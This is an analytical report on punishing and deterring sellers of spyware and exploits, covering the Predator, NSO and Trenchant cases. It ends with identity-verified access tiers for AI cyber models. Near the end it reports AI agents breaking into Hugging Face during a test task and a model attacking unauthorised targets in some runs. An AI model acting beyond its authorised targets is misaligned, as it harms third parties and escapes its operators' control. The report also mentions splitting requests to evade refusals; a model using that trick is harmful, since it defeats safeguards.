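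### Why no Greek official stood trial

The Greek government has denied buying or using Predator. More than two dozen of the Predator targets were also under EYP wiretaps, which makes a coincidence hard to believe but doesn't prove who operated the spyware. In July 2024, after an inquiry by a deputy prosecutor of the Supreme Court, the authorities cleared EYP and political officials of wrongdoing, leaving only private individuals to prosecute.

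The Athens judges sent the case back to prosecutors to look for further and more serious offences, possibly including espionage. The Supreme Court's chief prosecutor shelved the file a second time before he retired in July 2026, and his successor, Evangelos Bakelas, has refused to reopen it.

Bakelas most recently refused to reopen the file in November, after a serving EYP officer alleged that Predator had infected his phone. According to Δούνης, Bakelas reasoned that the officer had brought no new evidence, that his job alone couldn't justify an espionage inquiry, and that the two earlier decisions to shelve the file had created something close to a final judgment. Requiring new evidence is reasonable, because prosecutors who reopened closed files for every complaint could pursue suspects forever. But it is hard on victims of secret surveillance, because only an investigation could obtain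 most of the evidence they need to start one.

Koukakis ran into a similar problem in 2021, when parliament stopped the communications privacy authority from informing people whom EYP had watched on national security grounds. He had already asked the authority whether anyone was tapping his phone. He has since asked Greece's highest administrative court for the reasons for his surveillance. Κοντιάδης (2026) writes in *Σκάνδαλο υποκλοπών* that the court requested EYP's file eight months before the hearing, which falls on the day the appeal trial starts, and that it was still unclear whether EYP had supplied anything. Koukakis has also taken his case to the European Court of Human Rights, according to Dnews' *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court* (2026).

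The missing evidence may still come from the sellers. Skai.gr's *ΠΑΣΟΚ* (2026) reports that PASOK asked the Supreme Court prosecutor to intervene over a statement by Dilian. The party took the statement to imply that he had sold Predator to the Greek state and had no part in its use. The victims' lawyer, Zacharias Kesses, claims in Dnews' *Ζαχαρίας Κεσσές «NB Daily»: «Μην κάνεις μήνυση και εδώ είμαστε»* (2026) that Intellexa staff left digital traces in a classified document about cooperation between two secret services. He also claims that a company vehicle entered one of EYP's most secret sites.

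Both men have an interest in making these claims, since Dilian wants to shift the blame and Kesses wants a wider prosecution. But a seller facing prison has a strong reason to expose the customer, so prosecuting sellers could eventually make it easier to prosecute users too.

The sellers also face a civil claim, which eight people filed against Intellexa and individuals linked to it in July 2026. Ντάφλος (2026), in *Predator*, reports that the claim totals €7.6 million and that the hearing is set for 7 April 2027.

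A seller following the case would see some risk of prison, several years of litigation and perhaps a large bill, whereas an official would see a risk of losing their job. That difference could make companies more careful while governments keep looking for suppliers.

### Secrecy and state immunity

Nobody has gone to prison in the other EU countries where victims have sought justice. For *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, Rijtano (2026) interviewed victims in Greece, Spain, Poland, Hungary and Italy. She describes the Greek convictions as the first of their kind in Europe. Victims in Spain and Hungary told her that authorities had cited national security and refused them even basic information.

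In Poland, the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau requested the surveillance of Krzysztof Brejza while he was running an election campaign against the ruling party. Brejza says the people behind the surveillance gained access to 85,000 of his messages, and that national television broadcast altered versions to discredit him. The ruling party has since lost power, which should have made prosecution easier, but the criminal investigations are moving slowly.

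One Polish inquiry shows that a change of government may not be enough to bring a former official within reach of the law. Prosecutors accuse the former justice minister Zbigniew Ziobro of a series of offences, including paying for Pegasus from a fund meant for crime victims. In January 2026 he announced that Hungary had given him asylum. A politician who loses protection at home may find refuge in another EU country, at least while a friendly government is in office there.

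The surveillance in the Italian case may have been legal, which raises a different difficulty. The parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence services found their surveillance of three activists lawful, though the activists dispute the justification for it. If Italian law allows the surveillance, Italian police have no crime to investigate, even if a human rights court later condemns it.

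In June 2023 the European Parliament recommended a fund for victims' legal costs, an independent laboratory to examine their phones and a duty to notify people after surveillance. Rijtano reports that none of this had happened three years later. Sophie in 't Veld, who drafted the parliamentary inquiry's report, told her that governments "feel safe, untouchable".

Victims who sue a foreign government face state immunity, the rule that one country's courts generally don't judge the acts of another. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a claim by a man in Maryland who accused Ethiopia of infecting his computer with FinSpy, spyware made by the German company FinFisher. American law makes an exception for injuries, but only if the whole wrong took place in the United States, and Ethiopia had allegedly directed the infection from abroad.

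English judges have interpreted their own statute more generously. Ghanem al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist living in London, accused Saudi Arabia of infecting his phones with Pegasus, and in January 2026 the High Court awarded him about £3 million. He may have difficulty collecting the money. Even if Saudi Arabia pays, the money will come from its treasury, so the award gives the officials who chose the target little reason to act differently next time.

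### WhatsApp v. NSO

NSO tried to claim the same kind of protection as its customers. In the spring of 2019, Pegasus got into about 1,400 phones through a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature, whether or not the owners answered the call. WhatsApp and its parent company, now called Meta, sued NSO in California that October, accusing it of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal law against hacking), a similar California statute, and WhatsApp's terms of service.

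NSO replied that it had acted as an agent of foreign governments, so the immunity that covers their officials should also cover NSO. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, rejected this in November 2021. Its reasoning had two steps:

1. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects foreign states and their agencies. To count as an agency, a company must be an organ of the state or belong mostly to it. NSO was a private company and met neither condition.
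2. The Act is the only source of immunity for organisations. A company that fails its test can't fall back on the older, judge-made rules that still protect individual officials.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2023, leaving the ruling in place. A contractor that hacks phones for a government can therefore be sued in an American court, though the government that chose the targets probably can't.

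NSO had also long maintained that its customers, not NSO, operated Pegasus. WhatsApp's lawyers used testimony from NSO's own employees to argue that a customer did little more than enter a phone number, after which NSO's system did the rest. Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable in December 2024 without a trial on that question. She also penalised the company for failing to produce the Pegasus source code properly. NSO had received some help from the Israeli government, whose officials, The Guardian reported, seized documents from its offices in 2020 to keep them out of the case.

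In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, which exist to punish and deter. The punitive award was 376 times the compensation. The Supreme Court has said that the constitution rarely permits a ratio of ten or more, so in October 2025 Hamilton reduced it to nine:

9 × $444,719 = $4,002,471

The compensation covered WhatsApp's costs in dealing with the attack, not the harm to the people whose phones Pegasus had infected. Because this compensation was small, it also limited the punitive damages. After the reduction, NSO owed about $4.4 million in total. A company witness had told the jury that between 2018 and 2020 NSO normally charged European governments $7 million for the ability to hack 15 phones at a time. The reduced award was less than the price of one such contract, and a company that expected to pay it every few years could treat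 it as a business expense.

The injunction Hamilton issued at the same time is a much greater threat to NSO. It permanently bars the company from targeting WhatsApp, which billions of people use, and NSO argued that this could put it out of business. NSO appealed to the Ninth Circuit and asked to have the injunction suspended during the appeal.

There is little reason to think that the lawsuit deterred NSO. According to the court filings, NSO offered its customers another method of attacking through WhatsApp after the lawsuit began, and stopped only when changes to WhatsApp blocked that method some time after May 2020. A ban backed by penalties for contempt of court may work better, but it does not stop NSO's customers from attacking WhatsApp with another company's product.

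### Charges under export, torture and wiretapping laws

Prosecutors in Germany, France and the United States have used three other kinds of law against sellers.

The German case against four former FinFisher managers rests on foreign trade law. Prosecutors accuse them of selling surveillance software to Turkey's secret service for about €5 million without the necessary licence, and of disguising the real customer. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone in Turkey misused the software, or even whom it was used against. That makes the charge easier to prove, but it would deter only unlicensed sales. A seller whose licensing authority readily grants licences could make the same sale without risking this charge.

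After Amesys sold a monitoring system to Libya, some of its managers sold a successor to Egypt through a new company, Nexa Technologies. In 2021 French investigating judges placed executives of both companies under formal investigation for complicity in torture and, in the Egyptian case, also in enforced disappearances. Complicity in torture is a far more serious charge than a licensing offence and fits the harm better, but prosecutors must connect a sale in France with what a particular interrogator did in Tripoli or Cairo, and show that the sellers knew enough about it. An appeal court later annulled the measures against Nexa and its executives.

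Human rights groups made their first complaint about Amesys in 2011 and their complaint about FinFisher in 2019, but no one had gone to prison in either case by the time of the Athens verdict. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab told ICIJ that Dilian was the first executive of a spyware company to be convicted and sentenced to prison.

American prosecutors had a quicker success against stalkerware, the cheap spyware that people install on the phones and computers of partners or relatives. In January 2026 Bryan Fleming, the founder of pcTattletale, pleaded guilty in a federal court in San Diego. It was the first American conviction of a stalkerware maker in more than a decade. The wiretapping statute makes it a crime to sell or advertise a device if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that its design makes it mainly useful for secretly intercepting communications. Fleming had marketed the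 software to people who wanted to catch cheating spouses, which helped prosecutors.

Fleming was a convenient defendant because he ran the business openly from Michigan, whereas many competitors operate from abroad. The police could have arrested his customers, who were ordinary people, but there were more than 100,000 of them, so prosecuting one seller cost far less than prosecuting all the users. Stalkerware sellers in the United States now have some reason to worry, but companies that supply the American government don't, because the same statute exempts people who work under contract with the government.

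### Trade blacklists and sanctions

A government can also penalise a seller without a trial. If the US Commerce Department puts a firm on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, American companies need a licence to supply that firm with controlled goods, software or technology, and officials usually refuse to grant one. Treasury sanctions are harsher. They freeze any property the person or company has in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them. Foreign banks often refuse such clients too.

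| Date | US measure | Who it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Trade blacklist | NSO and its Israeli competitor Candiru |
| July 2023 | Trade blacklist | Four companies in the Intellexa group |
| March 2024 | Treasury sanctions | Dilian, Hamou and five Intellexa companies |
| September 2024 | Treasury sanctions | Bitzios, four other people and a company |
| December 2025 | Removal from sanctions | Hamou and two others |

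These measures require much less evidence than a prosecution, take effect at once, and reach people in countries that would never extradite them. But officials can withdraw them without explaining much, as Hamou's case shows. The Treasury took her off the list at the end of December 2025, and the Athens court convicted her eight weeks later. A US official said she and the other two had shown that they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa.

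The two decisions are compatible in principle. Sanctions are supposed to change behaviour, so they should end when a person leaves the business, while a criminal court punishes what the person did years before. If Hamou really left, the sanctions may have worked on her, but the Treasury published no evidence that would let outsiders judge that. A seller who believes that lobbying can end sanctions also has less reason to fear them.

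A US executive order of March 2023 also barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that endangers national security or that foreign governments have used to abuse human rights. This gave vendors that wanted American contracts, often the most valuable in the industry, a reason to refuse customers likely to cause a scandal. Because the incentive is profit, it doesn't depend on arresting anyone.

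### Did the sellers lose business?

NSO's finances got much worse after the blacklisting. The rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on its debts. In 2022 the American defence company L3Harris dropped a plan to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. NSO's chief executive told the jury in 2025 that the company had lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024.

It is unclear how much of this the blacklist caused. Israel's shorter export list and the newspapers' investigation of Pegasus came in the same few months and could also have driven customers away from NSO. The blacklisting may have made NSO cheaper to buy, but it didn't close the company, and a group of American investors took control of it in 2025.

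Intellexa also kept operating. ICIJ reports that someone used Predator to hack the phone of the Angolan journalist Teixeira Cândido in May 2024, two months after the first Treasury sanctions. Amnesty International found that Predator had targeted a human rights lawyer in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In June 2025 the security company Recorded Future described new Predator activity and signs of a customer in Mozambique. These cases show that sanctions didn't stop the business, but not whether it shrank. Researchers examine only a tiny share of the world's phones, so a few confirmed infections are compatible with a large fall in sales.

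Several vendors have changed their names. Hacking Team became Memento Labs in 2019 after a new owner took over. Nexa became RB 42 after the French investigation. Candiru has used at least five company names, but it adopted all of them before the United States blacklisted it, so they reflect a habit of secrecy more than an attempt to escape sanctions. A new name can help a vendor get past a bank's screening software or a customer's quick internet search, but it gives little protection against a prosecutor who can question the directors.

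Relocation is harder to measure. ICIJ found that several executives linked to Intellexa had set up businesses in Portugal, including a skincare company founded by Hamou. They may have been leaving the spyware trade or preparing to continue it under cover. The Atlantic Council treats changes of name and country as common in the industry, but a register entry rarely shows why a company moved. The Council's data therefore show that sellers can avoid attention, but not how often they did so for fear of punishment.

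The 2025 update identified 20 additional American investors, bringing the total to 31, more than from any other country. Americans were thus investing in the industry while the US government was blacklisting some of its best-known companies. Part of the increase may come from better searching, and an investment in one vendor isn't evidence of support for another. The US government could reach these investors more easily than anyone else in the market, but it had mostly aimed its measures at vendors and their managers. It is generally legal for an American to hold a stake in a company on the trade blacklist.

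## Insiders and brokers who sell exploits

Spyware vendors and intelligence agencies buy some of their exploits from outside researchers. An exploit is harder to keep track of than a spyware company because it is only a file. Someone can carry it out of an office on a portable drive and still have a copy after selling it.

### How the trade works

A researcher who finds a serious flaw in a phone can report it to the maker, which may pay a reward. Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million in 2025. The researcher can instead write an exploit and sell it to a government, a spyware vendor or a broker. Some of these researchers work alone, and others work for small firms such as Azimuth Security in Australia, which made the tool the FBI used in 2016 to unlock the iPhone of a terrorist in San Bernardino, California. Criminals have their own underground market, which the Russian security company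 BI.ZONE has studied (Antipov, 2026, *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*).

Breaking into a modern phone usually takes several exploits, each of which gets past one layer of protection. Brokers collect these exploits from different researchers and know which agencies want them. In interviews for a 2026 report in the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* series, brokers, researchers and managers of hacking companies described sales that pass through several brokers, each adding 10–15% to the price. If three brokers each add 15%, an exploit that earned its finder $1 million costs the final buyer about $1.52 million. These markups are only a rough guide, because the interviewees were anonymous and the Council calls the evidence on costs anecdotal.

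In September 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero advertised prices of $200,000 to $20 million for certain phone exploits. Such offers are partly publicity, and few sellers will ever have an exploit worth the top price.

Buyers often pay in instalments, because an exploit can become useless as soon as the software's maker fixes the flaw. The seller gets some money once the buyer has confirmed that the exploit works, and more for as long as it keeps working. This gives the seller a reason not to sell it to anyone else, since an exploit with more users is likely to be discovered sooner. The Council's interviewees said that some brokers still sell the same exploit to several vendors.

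After an exploit is sold, it is hard to establish who has it or where it came from. No register records the owners, one copy looks like another, and each broker may know only the previous seller and the next buyer. If an investigator has to question three brokers in turn, and each has a 50% chance of answering truthfully, the chance of tracing the exploit to its original seller is only 12.5%. Two researchers can also find the same flaw independently, so an exploit that resembles a company's secret product may not have leaked from that company.

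Attacks don't reveal much about the seller either. *BlueMoon Exploit Kit Chains Recent Chrome, Windows Zero-Days* (Arghire, September 2026) reported that several espionage groups were using the same kit, BlueMoon, which combined recent zero-days in Chrome and Windows. The groups may have bought it from the same broker, but one of them could equally have passed it to the others.

### The Williams case

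Peter Williams had more to lose than almost anyone a supplier could vet. He had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, an electronic spying agency. In 2016 he joined a firm that L3Harris, an American defence contractor, later merged with another to form Trenchant, which makes exploits for the United States and its closest allies. Williams became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024 and earned more than $775,000 that year.

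He began selling Trenchant's exploits in April 2022, when he lived in Australia, and continued after moving to Washington in July 2023. Police in a cooperating country could have arrested him at any time during those three years.

The journalist Kim Zetter reconstructed the scheme from court documents in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, published on her news site, Zero Day. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. Williams copied files from it to a portable drive, in Sydney and Washington, and removed anything that pointed to him or the company. He then sent them to Operation Zero under the name John Taylor. The broker paid him in cryptocurrency, which he converted through a service that generally doesn't require customers to identify themselves.

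He signed a separate contract for each of eight exploits or parts of exploits. The first was worth about $240,000, the last $500,000, and one of the others $2 million. Together the contracts were worth more than $4 million, so the remaining five averaged roughly $250,000 each. Prosecutors say he received about $1.3 million, around a third of the total. Some instalments depended on later support or on the exploits continuing to work, and it would have been very hard for him to sue a Russian broker for the rest.

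In October 2024 the FBI warned Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company put Williams in charge of the employee investigating the leak. According to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, Williams also had "super user" access to the secure network, which let him see all activity on it. In February 2025 he told a developer in London over a video call that the company was suspending him. Trenchant later fired the developer, who denies taking anything.

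The FBI was also running its own investigation. In June 2025 Williams sold the eighth exploit, days before agents first interviewed him. At that interview he explained how an insider could have stolen the code, and his explanation matched what he had done. On 6 August the agents confronted him with his contracts, receipts for the cryptocurrency payments and evidence of his anonymous email accounts, and he confessed.

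He pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets, each carrying up to ten years in prison (Insurance Journal, 2025). Prosecutors asked for nine years. On 24 February 2026 the court sentenced him to 87 months, followed by three years of supervision (Department of Justice, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). He also forfeited a house, watches and jewellery.

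The Department puts Trenchant's loss at $35 million, a figure Williams accepted in his plea agreement. That figure seems to come from his estimate, in an FBI interview, of what just two of the eight items were worth. Prosecutors wanted him to repay the full $35 million. Zero Day reports that the court, which had already ordered him to pay $1.3 million, later added $10 million for Trenchant and L3Harris, for a total of $11.3 million. None of these figures includes harm to people whose devices may have been hacked with the exploits.

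### Why the threat of prison didn't stop him

The authorities were slow to catch Williams because nobody noticed the thefts. Thirty months passed between his first sale and the FBI's warning to Trenchant, and the FBI took another ten months to confront him. Once it had the evidence and confronted him, he confessed at once and pleaded guilty within three months.

Becker's comparison of gain with expected punishment gives a rough idea of how Williams might have reasoned. At his 2024 salary, 87 months in prison cost him about $5.6 million in pay. With the $11.3 million in restitution, his conviction cost about $16.9 million, not counting the loss of his freedom and later career. A gain of $4 million would exceed the expected loss only if the chance of conviction was below about 24%. For the $1.3 million he actually received, the threshold is just under 8%. Williams couldn't have known the exact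 penalty in 2022, but it wouldn't have mattered to him if he expected never to be caught.

The eighth sale is harder to explain, because by then he knew that the FBI was investigating. He may have expected to be convicted for the first seven anyway, in which case one more would add little to his sentence and he had little reason to turn down $500,000. Supervising the internal inquiry may also have made him feel safer than he was. His lawyer said that job stress and exhaustion had impaired his judgement, and his family described money worries. Prosecutors replied that he simply wanted a more luxurious life.

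Williams must have feared being caught, because he used a false name and removed identifying details from the code, but the fear didn't stop him. Trenchant could have made those precautions less effective by keeping Williams, its general manager, out of the leak inquiry and by giving control of the access records to someone who couldn't copy the code.

### Operation Zero and the sanctions

Williams's buyer, Operation Zero, is still in a safe haven. It is the trading name of Matrix LLC, a St Petersburg company that Sergey Zelenyuk owns and runs. The Federal Register gives its founding date as 27 September 2021. Operation Zero has openly advertised for exploits and named the Russian government among its customers. It has said it will sell only to customers from non-NATO countries, according to the Treasury's announcement (reposted by digicat as *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*).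 The Treasury says the company resold the stolen Trenchant tools to at least one unauthorised user, but doesn't identify the user.

Zero Day reports that Williams discovered a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero, and that he made at least one more sale afterwards. His lawyer argued, perhaps correctly, that prosecutors had no evidence that he knew or intended that Operation Zero would resell to the Russian state, but Williams had chosen a buyer that advertised Russia as a customer.

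On the day of the sentencing, the Treasury imposed sanctions on Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and five associated people and companies. The five include Advance Security Solutions, a second exploit broker, with operations in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Uzbekistan, and Oleg Kucherov, a suspected member of the Trickbot ransomware gang. The State Department also sanctioned Zelenyuk and two of his companies under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets, which it had never used before. The law requires the government to impose at least five of twelve measures on a company, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The government chose to freeze property, restrict large loans, and forbid currency exchange, banking transactions and American investment.

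These measures matter little to a Russian company whose customers pay in roubles or cryptocurrency, but they matter more outside Russia. Zelenyuk had set up a company in the UAE to do business in Asia and the Middle East, and the Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) says he was probably trying, in part, to get round American sanctions on Russian bank accounts. The new sanctions also cover that company, so foreign banks may refuse to deal with it.

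The sanctions may restrain the people who sell to Operation Zero more than anyone else. Prosecutors could charge Williams with theft because the exploits belonged to his employer. An independent American researcher who sold the broker his own exploit in 2023 would not have stolen anything, and it was far from clear whether export rules covered such a sale. That sale would now be illegal without the Treasury's authorisation, and the Treasury can impose a civil penalty without proving that the seller knew the rules. Researchers in Russia can still sell to Operation Zero, and sanctions cannot retrieve the eight exploits it already has.

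Operation Zero's sales are private, so it is hard to tell whether its trade has shrunk. Its advertised prices might offer a clue. If researchers in cooperating countries have become afraid to deal with it, the company may have to offer more than rival brokers for the same kind of exploit. A general rise in prices wouldn't be evidence of that fear, since better phone security makes exploits more expensive for everyone.

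### Former spies and hackers for hire

Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, the three former American intelligence operatives who settled with US prosecutors in 2021, sold their skills to a foreign power. They worked in the UAE for an American company with a US licence, then moved to the Emirati firm DarkMatter for higher pay. There they helped build and run a system that could break into iPhones without any action by the owner. According to the US Department of Justice, they had been told several times that they needed a licence for such work, but carried on without one.

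Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to the terms, which included a lifetime ban on American security clearances. None of them went to prison. ExpressVPN, a privacy company where Gericke was a senior manager, kept him on after the settlement and said it had known the main facts of his career when it hired him.

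The difference in customers probably explains much of the gap between these penalties and Williams's 87 months. The UAE is an American partner, while Williams sold secrets that could help Russia spy on the United States and its allies. A former spy working for a friendly government therefore has less to fear, even though the people whose phones that government hacks may suffer just as much.

Hackers for hire break into email accounts and devices for private clients. Aviram Azari, an Israeli private investigator, hired hackers in India to target people including climate activists and critics of the German payments company Wirecard. Over nearly five years his clients paid him more than $4.8 million. American police arrested him when he travelled to the United States in 2019, and in November 2023 a court in New York sentenced him to 80 months in prison.

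The hackers have faced less risk of punishment. In a separate case in 2015, American prosecutors indicted Sumit Gupta, head of the Indian hacking company BellTroX, but he still hadn't stood trial in the United States when the court sentenced Azari. A middleman who meets clients and travels is easier to arrest than the hackers. Arresting him may also do more good, because the hackers then need another way to reach wealthy clients.

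### How common is insider misuse?

One reading of the Williams case is that deterrence failed where it should have been strongest. Williams had a career, a family and a house in Washington, and he worked in an industry that takes secrecy seriously, yet he sold exploits for three years. If the threat of prison didn't restrain him, a supplier can't expect it to restrain every verified customer.

On the other reading, Williams is famous because cases like his are rare. Only a few others are known, although many people in the industry could copy something worth more than their annual salary. In 2018 Israeli prosecutors accused a former NSO employee of stealing Pegasus code and trying to sell it for $50 million. The CIA programmer Joshua Schulte, who gave the agency's hacking tools to WikiLeaks, received a 40-year sentence in 2024 for that and other crimes. *Hacker wipes Romania's entire land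 registry database* (Cimpanu, July 2026) reported that the maker of Graykey, a tool police use to unlock phones, was suing a former employee for leaking an exploit.

The second reading depends on how many cases remain hidden, which nobody knows. The same few known cases could come from an honest profession or a corrupt one. Suppose 2,000 people in cooperating countries have access to secret exploits, and police catch four of them in ten years. If police catch half of all offenders, there were eight offenders, or 0.4% of the workforce. If they catch only 2%, there were 200, or 10% of the workforce.

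Detection rates may be low. The FBI warned Trenchant after some of the company's code had reached a foreign broker that was selling it. If Operation Zero had passed the exploits only to a Russian intelligence service that used them sparingly, Trenchant might never have known. The NSO employee was caught partly because the person he tried to sell to told the company.

A broker's purchase records would be the best way to measure how often insiders who sell exploits are caught. Investigators could compare the number of sellers who worked for companies like Trenchant with the number of prosecutions. But sellers who used false names would be hard to count, and Operation Zero's records are in St Petersburg. Companies could also give each employee a slightly different copy of a tool, so that a leaked copy would identify the person who took it. This would help trace leaks that came to light, but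 it wouldn't reveal exploits that a buyer kept secret.

Even a very low rate of misuse could result from careful hiring and good pay instead of fear of punishment. A company could test this by telling only some of its staff that it traces copies of its code, as a supplier could with its customers, but thefts are probably too rare for such a trial to show a difference. In the more honest of the two imagined worlds, the 2,000 people would include fewer than one new offender a year. The company would have to count smaller breaches, such as copying files to a portable drive without permission, and assume that whatever discourages those also discourages theft.

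## Identity checks for access to AI cyber models

Trenchant couldn't disable the copies of its exploits that Williams sold. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers has more control, because customers can only send requests to the model, and the developer can record those requests and close accounts. Since early 2026, leading developers have taken into account who is asking when deciding which requests their models should answer.

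### Why the wording of a request isn't enough

Suppose someone asks a model to write an exploit for a flaw that a software maker fixed last week. A hospital's security team might use the exploit to check that the fix works, while a criminal might use it to break into hospitals that haven't installed the fix. Both can send the same request, and the criminal can falsely claim to work for the hospital.

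*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives an example from biology, in which a user asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. If a model refuses such questions, honest scientists go without help, but answering them may help someone who has split a dangerous request into many innocent-looking ones. Better protection against jailbreaks doesn't solve this, because each question is acceptable on its own.

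Wybitul's proposed system would work in four steps:

1. The developer and outside experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk.
2. They choose a check for each category, such as proof of identity for moderate risks and an official biosafety certificate for high ones.
3. Software works out which category the model's answer belongs to.
4. If the user hasn't passed the check for that category, the system refuses. When the software is unsure, it may let the model answer but add logging and a safety review.

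An identity check would cost less than $2 per user. Wybitul expects it mainly to leave a trail for investigators and to deter misuse. Even a crude rule that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only about 0.85% of queries. The burden would probably be heavier for questions about computer security, because programmers deal with security in much of their ordinary work.

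The case for identity checks is strongest where a model would otherwise refuse, because honest users then gain a way to get access and lose nothing. Wybitul treats who is asking and why as one kind of context, but a passport establishes only who is asking. A certificate is better evidence of purpose because it shows that the holder does relevant work, but it does not rule out misuse, since Williams also had excellent credentials.

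Another approach, called differential access, would give defenders a lead over attackers. It has three levels. Under "Promote Access", developers spread low-risk tools as widely as they can. Under "Manage Access", they give riskier tools to vetted defenders and monitor their use. Under "Deny by Default", they reserve the most dangerous tools for a select few. Developers would choose users by how much other people depend on them and how securely they can handle the tool. A small business with poor security might therefore be refused access, even if the police could easily arrest its owner.

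### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI launched its scheme in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cyber work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). OpenAI added more tiers in April. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this fairly wide access with Anthropic's decision to give its new model, Mythos Preview, to only about 40 organisations.

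By May the scheme had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes:

- Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with the standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for tasks such as analysing malware and checking patches.
- Selected defenders of critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would also help with authorised penetration tests.

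OpenAI illustrated the levels with two requests. The first was for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The default model refused, but the version for verified defenders wrote the exploit. The second was to try the exploit on a live server. The verified defenders' version refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack and broke into a test server. Nothing in the second request showed that the user had permission to attack the server, so the safety of the answer depended on OpenAI's earlier check of the user.

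To get access, a person or organisation had to pass OpenAI's vetting and then secure the account with a phishing-resistant login method. From June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to turn on extra account protection, though organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems were strong enough. OpenAI monitored for misuse after granting access, and it still blocked requests from ordinary verified defenders to steal passwords, deploy malware or attack other people's systems.

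GPT-5.5-Cyber was more permissive than GPT-5.5 but was not meant to be much more capable. In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained to find zero-days and combine exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in Red, completed 95.0%.

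On that test, an impostor who got access to Blue would have gained almost nothing. But OpenAI chose the requests, and Blue also made it easier to find flaws, which attackers need to do too.

The current rules depend on the model. The table shows them as OpenAI described them in late November 2026.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
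| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Adults can apply for Blue as individuals. Red was open to approved individuals in August, but now only businesses can apply, and OpenAI makes few exceptions. Members may not resell access or build it into products for their own customers.

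OpenAI has reason to be stricter with the newer models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability. With suitable tools, such a model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that GPT-6 Cyber has the same rating and that requests to it through OpenAI's programming interface must normally come from approved networks.

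Identity checks do little about mistakes by the model itself. An honest customer whose model attacks the wrong server didn't intend a crime, so the threat of prison can't prevent the error. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing a task in a test environment. OpenAI later trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only authorised targets. In a test without extra safety instructions, it went beyond those targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor.

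### Anthropic's tiers and regional bar

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations Mythos Preview so they could secure important software. The project grew from about 50 members to roughly 200, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it couldn't release such models widely because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse.

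According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), Glasswing's members found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Refusing these organisations access would therefore have had a real downside, whatever it prevented.

A separate programme let vetted security teams use Anthropic's less powerful models with fewer safeguards. In October Anthropic merged it with Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models still block most cyber work. The merged scheme has three tiers, with the conditions set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

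- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government-issued photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie.
- Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised penetration testing. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each.
- Specialized Access is for organisations that test critical systems such as power grids. Each can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

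A small testing firm without an industry accreditation can still get Red Team Access if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. The fake American companies that former Conti members used to obtain Brute Ratel might have failed these requirements, though a patient gang could buy a genuine firm. Organisations must also confirm that they carry out background checks, so Anthropic partly relies on their word.

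Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. Anthropic also introduced 30-day retention for Fable 5, the model it released to the public in June with cyber safeguards.

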